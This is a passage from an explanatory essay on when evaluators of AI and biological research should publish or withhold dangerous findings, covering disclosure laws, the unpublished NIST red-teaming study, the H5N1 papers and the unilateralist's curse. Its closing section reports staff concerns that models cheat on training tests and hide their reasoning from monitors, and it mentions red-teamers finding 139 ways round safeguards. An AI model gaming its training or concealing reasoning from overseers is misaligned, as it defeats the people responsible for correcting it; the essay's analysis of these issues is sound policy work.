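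As a compromise, evaluators could publish how many hours they spent enhancing the model, or the general principle they used, such as giving it tools. But hours are a poor measure of skill. Evaluators could provide better evidence by running the model, with the same enhancements, on a harmless public benchmark where other teams have published scores. If they match the best of those scores, readers have some reason to trust their results on the dangerous tasks.

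Some of the experts also thought evaluators should be more open when they claim that a model *lacks* a dangerous capability. One reason is that if a model really can't help with an attack, a list of the questions it failed to answer is of little use to an attacker. The other is that a developer may rely on the claim and release the model with few safeguards. If the evaluators asked the wrong questions, nobody may find out until someone misuses the model, but outsiders who can see the method have a chance to find the mistake first.

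Both reasons are good, but the questions may not stay harmless. Questions that one model couldn't answer could be useful prompts for its successor, so an evaluator should consider how a stronger model would answer them before publishing the whole list.

Publishing more detail about reassuring results can also reveal which results are worrying. If a developer publishes its full methods for five models and only an overall risk level for the sixth, readers are likely to notice the change and infer the reason. This does little damage if the published risk level is "high", since that already tells readers the main point. It is a bigger problem for an evaluator who had hoped to disclose nothing.

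Many results are neither clearly reassuring nor clearly alarming. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Such a result could come from a very capable model or from a test too weak to settle the question. An outsider would need the detailed methods and interpretation to tell which, and the forum reserves those for trusted networks.

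Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may adopt ineffective measures if they act too early or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence. Withholding results as sensitive makes this choice harder for governments outside the network, because they have even less evidence than the developer.

### Two findings that researchers published in part

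In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues published *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. They had taken a model that their company used to look for new medicines and changed it to seek toxic compounds instead of avoiding them. It proposed a large number of compounds that it predicted would be highly toxic, including known chemical weapons. The researchers did not make any of the compounds, and they published what the model could do but withheld details that would have helped someone repeat the work.

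The fact itself was an idea hazard, since it showed misusers that the approach was worth trying. But it was also what other drug designers most needed to know, because many had never considered that their tools could be misused. Those readers lost little when the details were withheld. Withholding them probably didn't stop skilled chemists who already had similar software, for whom the idea was more useful than the details. It gave more protection against people who could not have worked out the details themselves.

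Urbina and colleagues also noted that they could delete the molecules but not their knowledge of how to recreate them. Destroying a dangerous record therefore only partly removes the hazard if the method is simple enough to remember.

In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann and others published a study in *Science* of the software that DNA suppliers use to check orders for dangerous sequences. They found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that the software often failed to recognise the DNA that encodes them. Before publishing, they worked with the software's makers on a fix. They put the sensitive data under managed access, so researchers have to apply for it and somebody checks who they are and why they want it.

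This worked well because a few easily identified companies make the screening software, and they could update it without the public having to do anything. Urbina and colleagues had no comparable group to warn. No single program can stop someone from making a predicted molecule, so the researchers could not have waited for a fix before publishing.

The fix improved the software, but it still didn't catch everything. In July 2026, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues returned to the subject in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. The paper's 13 authors include people from Microsoft, DNA suppliers and a non-profit that works on DNA screening. Researchers who find one flaw in a defence are often the best people to look for the next, and keeping good records of the first makes the search easier.

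### What the law requires

Three sets of rules affect what the largest AI developers may keep to themselves. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has a voluntary code of practice, and the European Commission describes the code's safety chapter as relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

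| Rules | What developers must keep | What they must publish | What they may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Whatever they redact from the documents they publish, for five years | Summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved | What they need to redact for public safety, national security, cybersecurity, trade secrets or legal reasons |
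| EU code | A detailed description of their evaluations, including results, for at least 10 years after the model goes on the market | A summary, if it is needed to assess or reduce serious risks | Anything that would undermine safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |

*California SB 53 September 2025* (California Legislature, 2025) requires companies to publish summaries if they have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that redacts material must describe what kind it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. The law also bars these companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

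These rules fit tiered disclosure quite well. The public learns the result and that something is missing, while the company keeps the full version. But the duty to keep information covers only what a company has redacted from a document. A company that writes a vague summary in the first place redacts nothing, so the duty doesn't apply. The ban on misleading statements limits how vague the summary can be, but an accurate summary can still contain very little information.

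SB 53 also leaves the choice of tests largely to the developer. The developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses dangerous capabilities, and then comply with it. It has to summarise only the assessments it carries out under that framework. If the framework doesn't call for a test and the developer never runs it, the developer has no result to disclose.

New York came close to a stronger rule on records. The version the governor signed in December 2025 required large developers to record and retain information on the specific tests they used and the results, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that she had negotiated an amendment, which she signed in March 2026. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces the original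 provisions. Its sections on transparency and reporting don't require developers to keep these records, and its redaction rule matches California's almost word for word.

The final act also omits the third-party audits in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. That makes losing the record-keeping duty more serious, because an auditor is the person most likely to ask for the records.

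Both states require large developers to send a state office summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public-records laws, but the exemption covers only the state's copy, so it only partly addresses the worry about compelled disclosure.

They also use a version of counterfactual availability. Catastrophic risk excludes the risk from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a *foundation model* (a large general-purpose AI model). Developers can therefore point to a textbook or a website but not to a rival's chatbot, which removes one way for them to use earlier releases by other developers to excuse their own.

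Europe's rules on records are much stricter. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commit to keeping a detailed description of their evaluations, with results and strategies, and giving it to the EU's AI Office on request. The AI Office can also ask for evidence of the key decisions they made in assessing risks. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* explains that the duty to document comes from the AI Act itself.

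Under the code, a company can also show that its evaluations are reproducible by securely giving the AI Office its data, code and elicitation techniques. A regulator could then check the enhancements that the Frontier Model Forum's experts could not agree to publish. But the American laws handle public summaries better in one respect, because the code allows companies to remove sensitive material without marking or explaining the removals, so readers may not realise that anything is missing.

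These rules all apply to developers, so an independent evaluator who has never trained such a model has none of these duties. New York also exempts universities in the state when they do academic AI research. Outside evaluators therefore have to decide for themselves what to record and what to say about the parts they leave out.

### When hazard becomes an excuse

Someone who withholds a finding because it is dangerous usually can't prove the danger without revealing the finding. This lets others withhold embarrassing findings by claiming they are dangerous, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which reason is real. The rules make this excuse easier to use by listing safety and commercial reasons together. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, gives both misuse and proprietary concerns as reasons to keep training data private.

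For example, one American study was never published. In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days in Arlington, Virginia, trying to get several AI systems to misbehave. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety group. The researchers tested systems including Meta's Llama model and a program that generates video avatars, and representatives of the companies attended.

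According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. One system gave out information about joining terrorist groups when asked in certain languages. Others revealed personal data or helped with cyberattacks. The researchers also used the exercise to test NIST's own framework for AI risks, and reportedly found some of its categories too vague to be useful.

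NIST never released the completed study. In the note *unofficial publication* (2025), a participant confirms that the team wrote a report of the weaknesses and exploits, and invites readers to draw their own conclusions from the timing, January 2025. Several people familiar with the matter told *Wired* that officials had held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment.

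The evidence for a political motive is fairly good but incomplete. It comes mostly from unnamed sources, who don't all give the same explanation. One participant suspected hostility to work on diversity, while another theory was that the government had become more interested in weapons of mass destruction. A former NIST employee said releasing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too, so the change of government may not be the whole explanation.

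Reportedly, none of these people said that the report was too dangerous to publish. NIST could plausibly have made that claim, because a list of 139 ways around safeguards is an obvious information hazard. The best way to test such a claim is to ask which parts of the report it covers. Under the forum's tiers, which were written for biology but are a reasonable guide here, NIST would have given the specific methods to the companies and kept them private until the companies had fixed the weaknesses or a set period had passed. It could still have published the number of methods, the general types of failure and the problems with its own framework. Other evaluators using that framework needed to know that some of its categories were vague, and this information would have been of very little use to a misuser.

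The silence had a drawback even if every company at the exercise fixed its product. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for the same kind of testing, according to The Decoder. Whoever does that testing may repeat work the government has already paid for.

A developer can also avoid testing its model by saying that the tests are too dangerous to run. If it has promised to delay any model that proves able to help with biological weapons, it has a reason not to find out whether its model can. The tests may indeed be too dangerous in particular cases, such as when one requires training a harmful version of the model. But if the developer is about to sell the model to millions of people, some of them will try the same things with fewer precautions. A developer that considers even a carefully supervised test too dangerous needs to explain why the model is safe to release.

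### Signs of good faith

An evaluator with honest reasons for withholding a finding can take steps that would be inconvenient for someone with dishonest ones.

A researcher can write down the full result when they get it and publish a cryptographic hash of the document, as Anthropic did for its unfixed software flaws. The hash does not prove that the document was complete or accurate when it was written, and it is useless if the researcher deletes the file. Leaving a second copy with another organisation is safer, if one can store it securely.

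Someone outside the company can read the unredacted version and say publicly whether the redactions are justified, as SecureBio did when it reviewed the biological section of Anthropic's Risk Report. The EU code has a useful definition of an independent outsider, which requires that they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and are free to reach their own conclusions. Few people have both that independence and enough knowledge of biological weapons, and those who do may depend on developers for access to the next model. A reviewer is more convincing if the developer has promised in advance that a critical review will not affect access.

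Developers should apply the same rule for sharing to welcome and unwelcome results. Suppose a developer tests ten models and gets worrying results for three. If it publishes only the seven reassuring results, readers will see a perfect record and may conclude that the whole technology is safe. Each decision to withhold might look reasonable on its own, so reviewing them one at a time may not reveal the pattern.

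Announcing a disclosure rule before running the test lets a developer reconcile this with the forum's advice to share less when a model turns out to be dangerous. The developer might promise to publish the overall risk level whatever the result, and to withhold the detailed methods only if the model crosses a stated threshold. The amount of detail then depends on the danger, and the developer can't choose a different rule after seeing the score.

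Whoever withholds a finding can set a date to review that decision. On that date, anyone who wants to keep the finding secret has to justify doing so, rather than leaving others to argue for its release. The reviewer should check whether the weakness still exists and whether others have since published it. An earlier review is worthwhile if the original reason for secrecy no longer applies, for instance because the developer has fixed the weakness or withdrawn the model.

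## Why careful evaluators disagree about the same finding

In 2011, two teams of virologists altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu might spread between people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin sent its own to *Nature*.

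The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the U.S. government, recommended in December that the journals leave out key details. At the end of March 2012, the board considered revised versions and reversed itself. All 18 voting members supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper. Twelve members supported publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications, and six opposed it.

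### What changed in three months

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains both decisions. Nobody had known whether H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals until the experiments showed that it could. The board wanted health officials to know this, but it feared that the full papers would enable others to make a dangerous strain. Butler and Ledford reported in *US Biosecurity Board Revises Stance on Mutant-Flu Studies* (2012) that the board also feared more laboratories would start working on the viruses, making an accidental release more likely.

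The papers had changed by March. Fouchier clarified in his new version that his airborne viruses had not killed the ferrets, and he discussed the public health benefits at greater length, according to *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*, a news report from CIDRAP, an American infectious disease centre. Kawaoka's virus, a hybrid of H5N1 and another flu virus, had not killed any ferrets either, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*.

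The board also had new, unpublished data on how H5N1 was evolving in nature, which persuaded most members that knowing the mutations could help people monitor the virus. The members received a classified security briefing as well.

Redaction had also proved less practical than the board had hoped. According to CTV News, export control laws would have prevented anyone from sharing the missing details with the scientists who needed them. One board member said after the March meeting that the board would have preferred to stick to redaction. If so, some members may have voted for publication because they had lost redaction as a middle option, not because they had come to think publication was safe.

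The 12 members in the majority concluded that Fouchier's paper would not enable anyone to do harm in the near term, because his mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. The other six concluded that it would, because his viruses appeared to be as dangerous as the original strain, which was known to be highly dangerous to humans. The majority seems to have relied on what happened to the ferrets, and the minority on what the original strain does to people.

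They also disagreed about the benefits. The minority doubted that wild viruses would evolve the same way as the laboratory ones, and feared that looking for these mutations might distract people from more important ones. It added that existing monitoring was too slow to catch a highly transmissible flu before it spread.

All 18 members had the same papers and the same secret briefing, so unequal access to evidence does not explain the split.

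### Three readings of the mousepox paper

The 2001 mousepox paper, which reported the creation of a virus that killed vaccinated mice, also divided its readers. Lewis and colleagues describe three opinions. Some people saw the paper as a recipe that should not have been published, because they thought information on how someone might alter smallpox could only endanger society. Others thought it had helped defenders by showing that a vaccine alone might not be enough, which prompted work on drugs against smallpox. The Australian scientists who considered the result predictable concluded that the experiment should not have been done at all.

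People usually call a result predictable to argue that publishing it does little harm. These scientists instead argued that because the result was predictable, the experiment was not worth doing.

The Australian government thought publication was safer, largely because it worried that another team might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising how dangerous the result could be. This is a good argument for publishing if most virologists would not have seen the danger, but critics believed the result was predictable, which would make the argument weak.

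### Baselines, misusers and secrets

Evaluators often disagree about a finding because they compare it with different baselines. Suppose a red team discovers a way of prompting a public chatbot that gives beginners a 6% chance of completing a dangerous task. Their chance is 5% with ordinary prompting and 2% with only a search engine, so the new technique adds 4 percentage points over the search engine but only 1 over ordinary prompting. If publishing the technique would help defenders enough to make up for a 2-point increase, an evaluator who uses the search engine as the baseline will withhold it, and one who uses ordinary prompting will publish it. They can resolve the disagreement by finding out what misusers would use without the new technique.

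The baseline mattered for H5N1 too. According to Lewis and colleagues, each of the mutations in Fouchier's virus already existed in some natural strain, though no single strain had all of them. Evaluators who expect the mutations to combine naturally soon will think publication adds little danger and provides a useful warning, while those who think this will probably never happen will see a new danger that scientists created.

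Evaluators also have different misusers in mind. If a technique requires a well-equipped laboratory, an evaluator worried about lone amateurs may see no harm in publishing it, while one worried about hostile states may want to keep it secret. Evidence about who is trying to cause harm, and what they can do, would help them agree.

Even people who imagine the same sort of misuser can disagree widely about his abilities. Before the results of the Active Site laboratory trial were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median virologist expected 30% of novices with only the internet to complete the three core tasks. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of accurate predictions, expected 8%. The actual figure was 6.6%. Virologists may have forgotten how hard these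 tasks are for a beginner, but the survey included only 17 of them, so the difference between the groups is uncertain.

Two careful people can also disagree because only one of them has seen secret evidence. An official who has read an intelligence report that a terrorist group is looking for a particular technique has a good reason to withhold a finding that describes it, while an evaluator who has not seen the report may have an equally good reason to publish. Showing the evaluator the report could resolve the disagreement, but if the official is not allowed to, the evaluator has to decide how far to trust the official. That is difficult because officials sometimes withhold results for political reasons.

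### Two readings of one trial

People can disagree about what the same evidence shows. In the Active Site trial, slightly fewer novices completed the core tasks with AI than without it. Hong and colleagues reported a P value of 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time.

One reader sees no significant difference and concludes that the models of mid-2025 did not help. Another sees that the confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62 and concludes that AI may have more than doubled novices' chances. The interval does include a doubling, but a rough calculation from the counts suggests that the observed result is about two and a half times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled the success rate.

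How much this should change someone's mind depends on what they believed before. Suppose two people consider only these two possibilities. If the first gave a doubling a 20% chance before the trial, he should now give it about 9%. If the second gave it 80%, she should now give it about 61%. The trial has made both less worried, but a government that restricts models whenever a doubling is more likely than not would still restrict this one based on her estimate, though not on his.

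More evidence could reduce disagreement among evaluators. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as Active Site had.

### How experts estimate a disaster that has not happened

Disagreements about very rare disasters are much harder to settle because there are so few cases to learn from. The largest study so far of expert opinion on AI and biological weapons, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. It asked them for the probability that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. It also asked how that probability would change if AI reached various levels of capability, and if governments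 and companies adopted various safeguards.

| Scenario | Median expert's estimate of the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| No added assumptions | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but developers guard against jailbreaks and DNA suppliers must screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

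The typical expert therefore thought AI could make such an epidemic several times as likely, but that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. The effect of safeguards is relevant to disclosure because a finding that leads to effective ones could prevent much more harm than a finding that only informs people of the danger.

The confidence intervals in the institute's charts show how precisely the study estimated the median answer, not how much the experts disagreed. Parry and colleagues report the spread of answers from a separate group of 77 people, whom they asked a slightly broader question that also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

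Such a difference can easily reverse a decision. For example, publishing a finding might make an epidemic that kills 100,000 people a tenth more likely, but also save 20 lives a year by exposing bad medical advice. If the existing risk of the epidemic is 0.005% a year, publication adds an expected 0.5 deaths a year and is clearly worthwhile, but if the risk is 1% a year, it adds 100 expected deaths a year and is clearly not worthwhile.

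#### How the forecasts compared with later results

Some of the forecasts have already turned out to be wrong. One group underestimated how well AI would do on a written test, and another overestimated how much it would help novices. Most participants in the 2025 study expected AI to match the top virologists on the test only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The median forecast among the people Parry and colleagues surveyed was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did.

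This makes the 1.5% figure hard to interpret. AI has met the condition attached to it, but the later group, which answered after o3 had passed the test, still gave a median of 0.3%. The two groups were different people, so this could be a coincidence. Or the experts who were asked to imagine an AI as good as a virologist on a test may have assumed that it could also do much of a virologist's other work. If so, their forecast no longer applied when AI passed the test without those other skills.

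Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 people answered again, knowing the results of the trial. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Opinions also moved closer together, but the respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

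The 15 forecasters who predicted the trial's results most accurately still disagreed about the risk of an epidemic. The middle half of their estimates in the first survey ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%. This isn't surprising, because the risk also depends on how many people want to cause an epidemic and how often laboratories have accidents, which the trial could not measure.

Experts have long disagreed about this. Eurasia Review's *Experts Disagree Over Bioweapons Threat* reports that Crystal Boddie and colleagues questioned 59 experts about bioweapons and found their opinions quite diverse.

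### Disagreements about values

Two evaluators could agree on every probability and still disagree about publishing, because they differ over who has the burden of proof. The NSABB supports unrestricted communication of research unless someone could directly misuse it in a way that poses a significant near-term risk, or the risks are so great that no benefit could justify them. Under that rule, opponents of publication have to show that a paper is dangerous. Once the majority decided that Fouchier's paper would not help anyone do harm soon, it had little reason to hold the paper back. A board that required researchers to show that their work was safe might have reached the opposite conclusion from the same facts.

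Two evaluators may agree that publishing a finding has a 70% chance of doing more good than harm and still disagree about whether to publish it. An evaluator who requires better than even odds will publish, while one who requires 90% will not. A 90% requirement makes sense if wrongly publishing would be nine times as bad as wrongly withholding, and evidence about the possible harm can help show whether it would be. But evidence cannot settle whether scientists should have to justify publishing or other people should have to justify stopping them.

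Evaluators also differ in how much weight they give to people who are worst off. In the earlier example of the hospital records system, immediate publication led to 10 attacks on hospitals and 20 on clinics, while helping the clinics first led to 40 on hospitals and 4 on clinics. The evaluator should help the clinics first only if an attack on a clinic counts more than about 1.9 times as much as an attack on a hospital. Research could show how much an attack harms a clinic's patients, but not how much extra weight those patients deserve because they were already worse off.

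Evaluators with different jobs may disagree partly because they have different duties, and so different values. Their jobs also affect what they notice and what others will blame them for. People may blame a security official for approving a paper that terrorists later use, but they are unlikely to blame him for blocking one that would have helped researchers develop a vaccine. He therefore has a reason to be more cautious than a public health official who makes the same estimates of the risks and benefits.

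In February 2012, between the two NSABB decisions, the World Health Organization brought together 22 people to discuss the H5N1 papers, and they favoured full disclosure. According to The Manitoban, the group included Fouchier and Kawaoka themselves, the Indonesian and Vietnamese scientists who had supplied the virus samples, several leading flu experts and the editor of *Nature*. Many had a professional interest in seeing such work published, but that alone was not a reason to dismiss their opinion, since they also knew a great deal about flu and some came from countries where the virus was already circulating.

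People's roles do not completely determine their views. Anthony Fauci attended the same meeting and continued to support the NSABB's advice to withhold the details, although he directed an institute within NIH, the American agency that had funded the research.

### The unilateralist's curse

If several evaluators have the same finding and any of them can publish it, their disagreement makes publication more likely. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, show that if each person acts on their own judgement, someone will go ahead more often than is optimal, even if everyone wants only the common good.

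Suppose publishing a finding has a true value of −1, meaning it does net harm. Each evaluator estimates that value with a random error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if the estimate is above zero. A single evaluator will publish about 16% of the time. With five evaluators whose errors are independent, the chance that none publishes is 0.84^5, or about 42%. At least one will therefore publish about 58% of the time, even though each is as cautious as the single evaluator.

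This happens because the person with the highest estimate decides. Among five evaluators, the highest estimate averages about +0.16, even though the true value is −1. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the similar *winner's curse*, in which the winner of an auction tends to be the person who most overestimated the item's value.

The curse also applies to vetoes. If a finding's true value is +1 but any one of five people can block it, someone will wrongly block it 58% of the time.

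| Who decides | Chance of publishing a finding worth −1 | Chance of publishing a finding worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of five can publish | 58% | More than 99% |
| Any one of five can block | Less than 1% | 42% |
| A majority of five | 3% | 97% |

A veto may still be the best rule for findings that could cause a catastrophe, since it almost never lets a harmful one through, but it suppresses more than half of the useful ones.

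These figures assume that the evaluators' errors are independent, and in practice they often are not. If all five evaluators relied on the same faulty benchmark and made the same error, they would all publish or all refuse. They would then publish the harmful finding 16% of the time, whether any one of them could publish alone or a majority had to agree. Shared errors therefore weaken the unilateralist's curse, but also reduce the benefit of requiring a majority vote.

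Evaluators who cannot consult one another can lower the risk of publishing a harmful finding by setting a stricter threshold. If each of the five publishes only when his estimate is above about 0.83, the harmful finding is published 16% of the time instead of 58%. A finding worth +1 is still published more than 98% of the time, because only one of the five needs an estimate above the threshold. But to set the threshold, an evaluator needs a rough idea of how many others have the finding and could publish it.

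#### Whether going it alone is usually good

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that much of what we now regard as progress came from people who defied general opinion, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands. It quotes a later version of the Bostrom paper, which concedes that following the principle throughout history might not have done good overall. The essay adds that people already have plenty of reasons to conform, including punishment, loyalty and the desire for promotion.

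This is a fair objection to a general rule against acting alone. But people are more likely to remember dissenters who turned out to be right, so a list of famous ones makes dissent look better than it was. The essay also accepts that some areas, such as sharing weapons technology, need particular caution, but argues that the dangers there are widely understood and that well-meaning people acting alone play at most a minor part. That argument is less convincing for AI, because many independent researchers can test a public model, and a well-meaning researcher may publish a dangerous technique without realising what it adds.

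A reader of the essay pointed out that the mathematics applies only if everyone is aiming at the same common good. If an official keeps a finding secret to protect his department, an evaluator should not count his opposition to releasing it as an honest estimate of what the finding is worth.

### What can reduce disagreement

A majority vote works well against random errors, but its result also depends on who votes. In December 2011, the biosecurity advisers on the NSABB recommended withholding details of the H5N1 research. Two months later, a WHO meeting full of flu researchers favoured publishing it in full. The difference in membership probably explains part of the disagreement, though the WHO meeting had also seen new data. Panel members from several professions are less likely to share the same error, but each added member has to see the finding and could leak it. If four people are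 added and each has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 8%.

Evaluators can do even better by averaging their independent estimates before they decide. The five in the example would then publish the harmful finding only about 1% of the time, compared with 3% under a majority vote. A vote gives equal weight to someone who thinks publication would be slightly useful and someone who thinks it would be disastrous, while an average reflects the difference. Averaging works only if people give honest estimates, because someone who wants to win can exaggerate.

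It also helps if people state their *cruxes*, the beliefs that, if false, would change their decision. The NSABB published the reasons of both the majority and the minority, so readers can see that the members disagreed about how dangerous Fouchier's viruses were. Scientists can study that question, but they couldn't have identified it from the 12 to 6 vote alone. But people may not give their real reasons, or may not know them. If the board really would have preferred redaction, the most important question was a legal one, which experiments with ferrets couldn't have answered.

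Structured forecasting goes further because people put numbers on their beliefs and say in advance how new evidence would change them. Parry and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that someone repeated the trial with newer models and 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Given that result, the median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The respondents expected a lower success rate, with a median forecast of 7% for the AI group in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Repeating the trial would test these forecasts.

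Nobody can check forecasts of the epidemic itself in the same way, because at 0.3% a year we would expect one roughly every 330 years. A good record on shorter-term questions is some reason to trust a forecaster, but that accuracy may not extend to such rare events. The questions can also be hazardous. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* explains that the organisers of a 2022 forecasting tournament kept a question out of the main event because of concerns about information hazards, and asked about engineered pathogens in a separate survey.

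Fixing a threshold before anyone knows the result can also limit disagreement. People who disagree about the risks in general may still agree on what to do if a test gives a particular result, and it is easier to be fair before anyone knows who will lose. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold in its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A threshold OpenAI had chosen earlier therefore affected how it handled a valuable product.

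Most of the framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical, so OpenAI had a good reason to rewrite it. But if a developer can change a threshold just as a model reaches it, the old arguments will start again when the stakes are highest. It would be better to apply changes only to later models, unless the change makes the rules stricter. The rules should also specify what happens when a test is inconclusive, since "could not rule out" will probably be a common result.

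### Divided staff at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI employees were divided over unreleased models that many of them considered too powerful to release safely. The report, relayed in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. Some employees thought the companies could fix the problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models. They were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

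The employees were mainly worried that models learn to cheat on the tests used to train them and increasingly hide their reasoning from the people who monitor them. One researcher told Axios that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Anthropic replied that it might hold back releases even if doing so hurt the company, and OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

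The sources are unnamed, so outsiders cannot tell what they had seen or whether they had a personal interest in the outcome. Two dozen people are also too few to show how common each opinion is. And the employees disagree about whether to train and release models, not about whether to publish findings.

Some of the same causes still seem to produce disagreement. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, which challenges anyone whose baseline assumes that an unreleased model is harmless. Experiments could show whether a new training method stops models from cheating, which might persuade some people who want to halt training. But they could not settle how much danger to outsiders is acceptable in return for better models, or whether a company should have to prove that a model is safe before training it.

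The employees who spoke to Axios also had to decide whether to disclose what they knew. Among thousands of staff, a few who overestimate the benefits of talking to a journalist are enough to produce a story, so a single leak would be weak evidence that most colleagues thought it wise. More than two dozen sources are stronger evidence, unless they all persuaded one another. They mostly disclosed a general warning, which gives the public and lawmakers a reason to ask questions but very little that someone could copy to cause harm.
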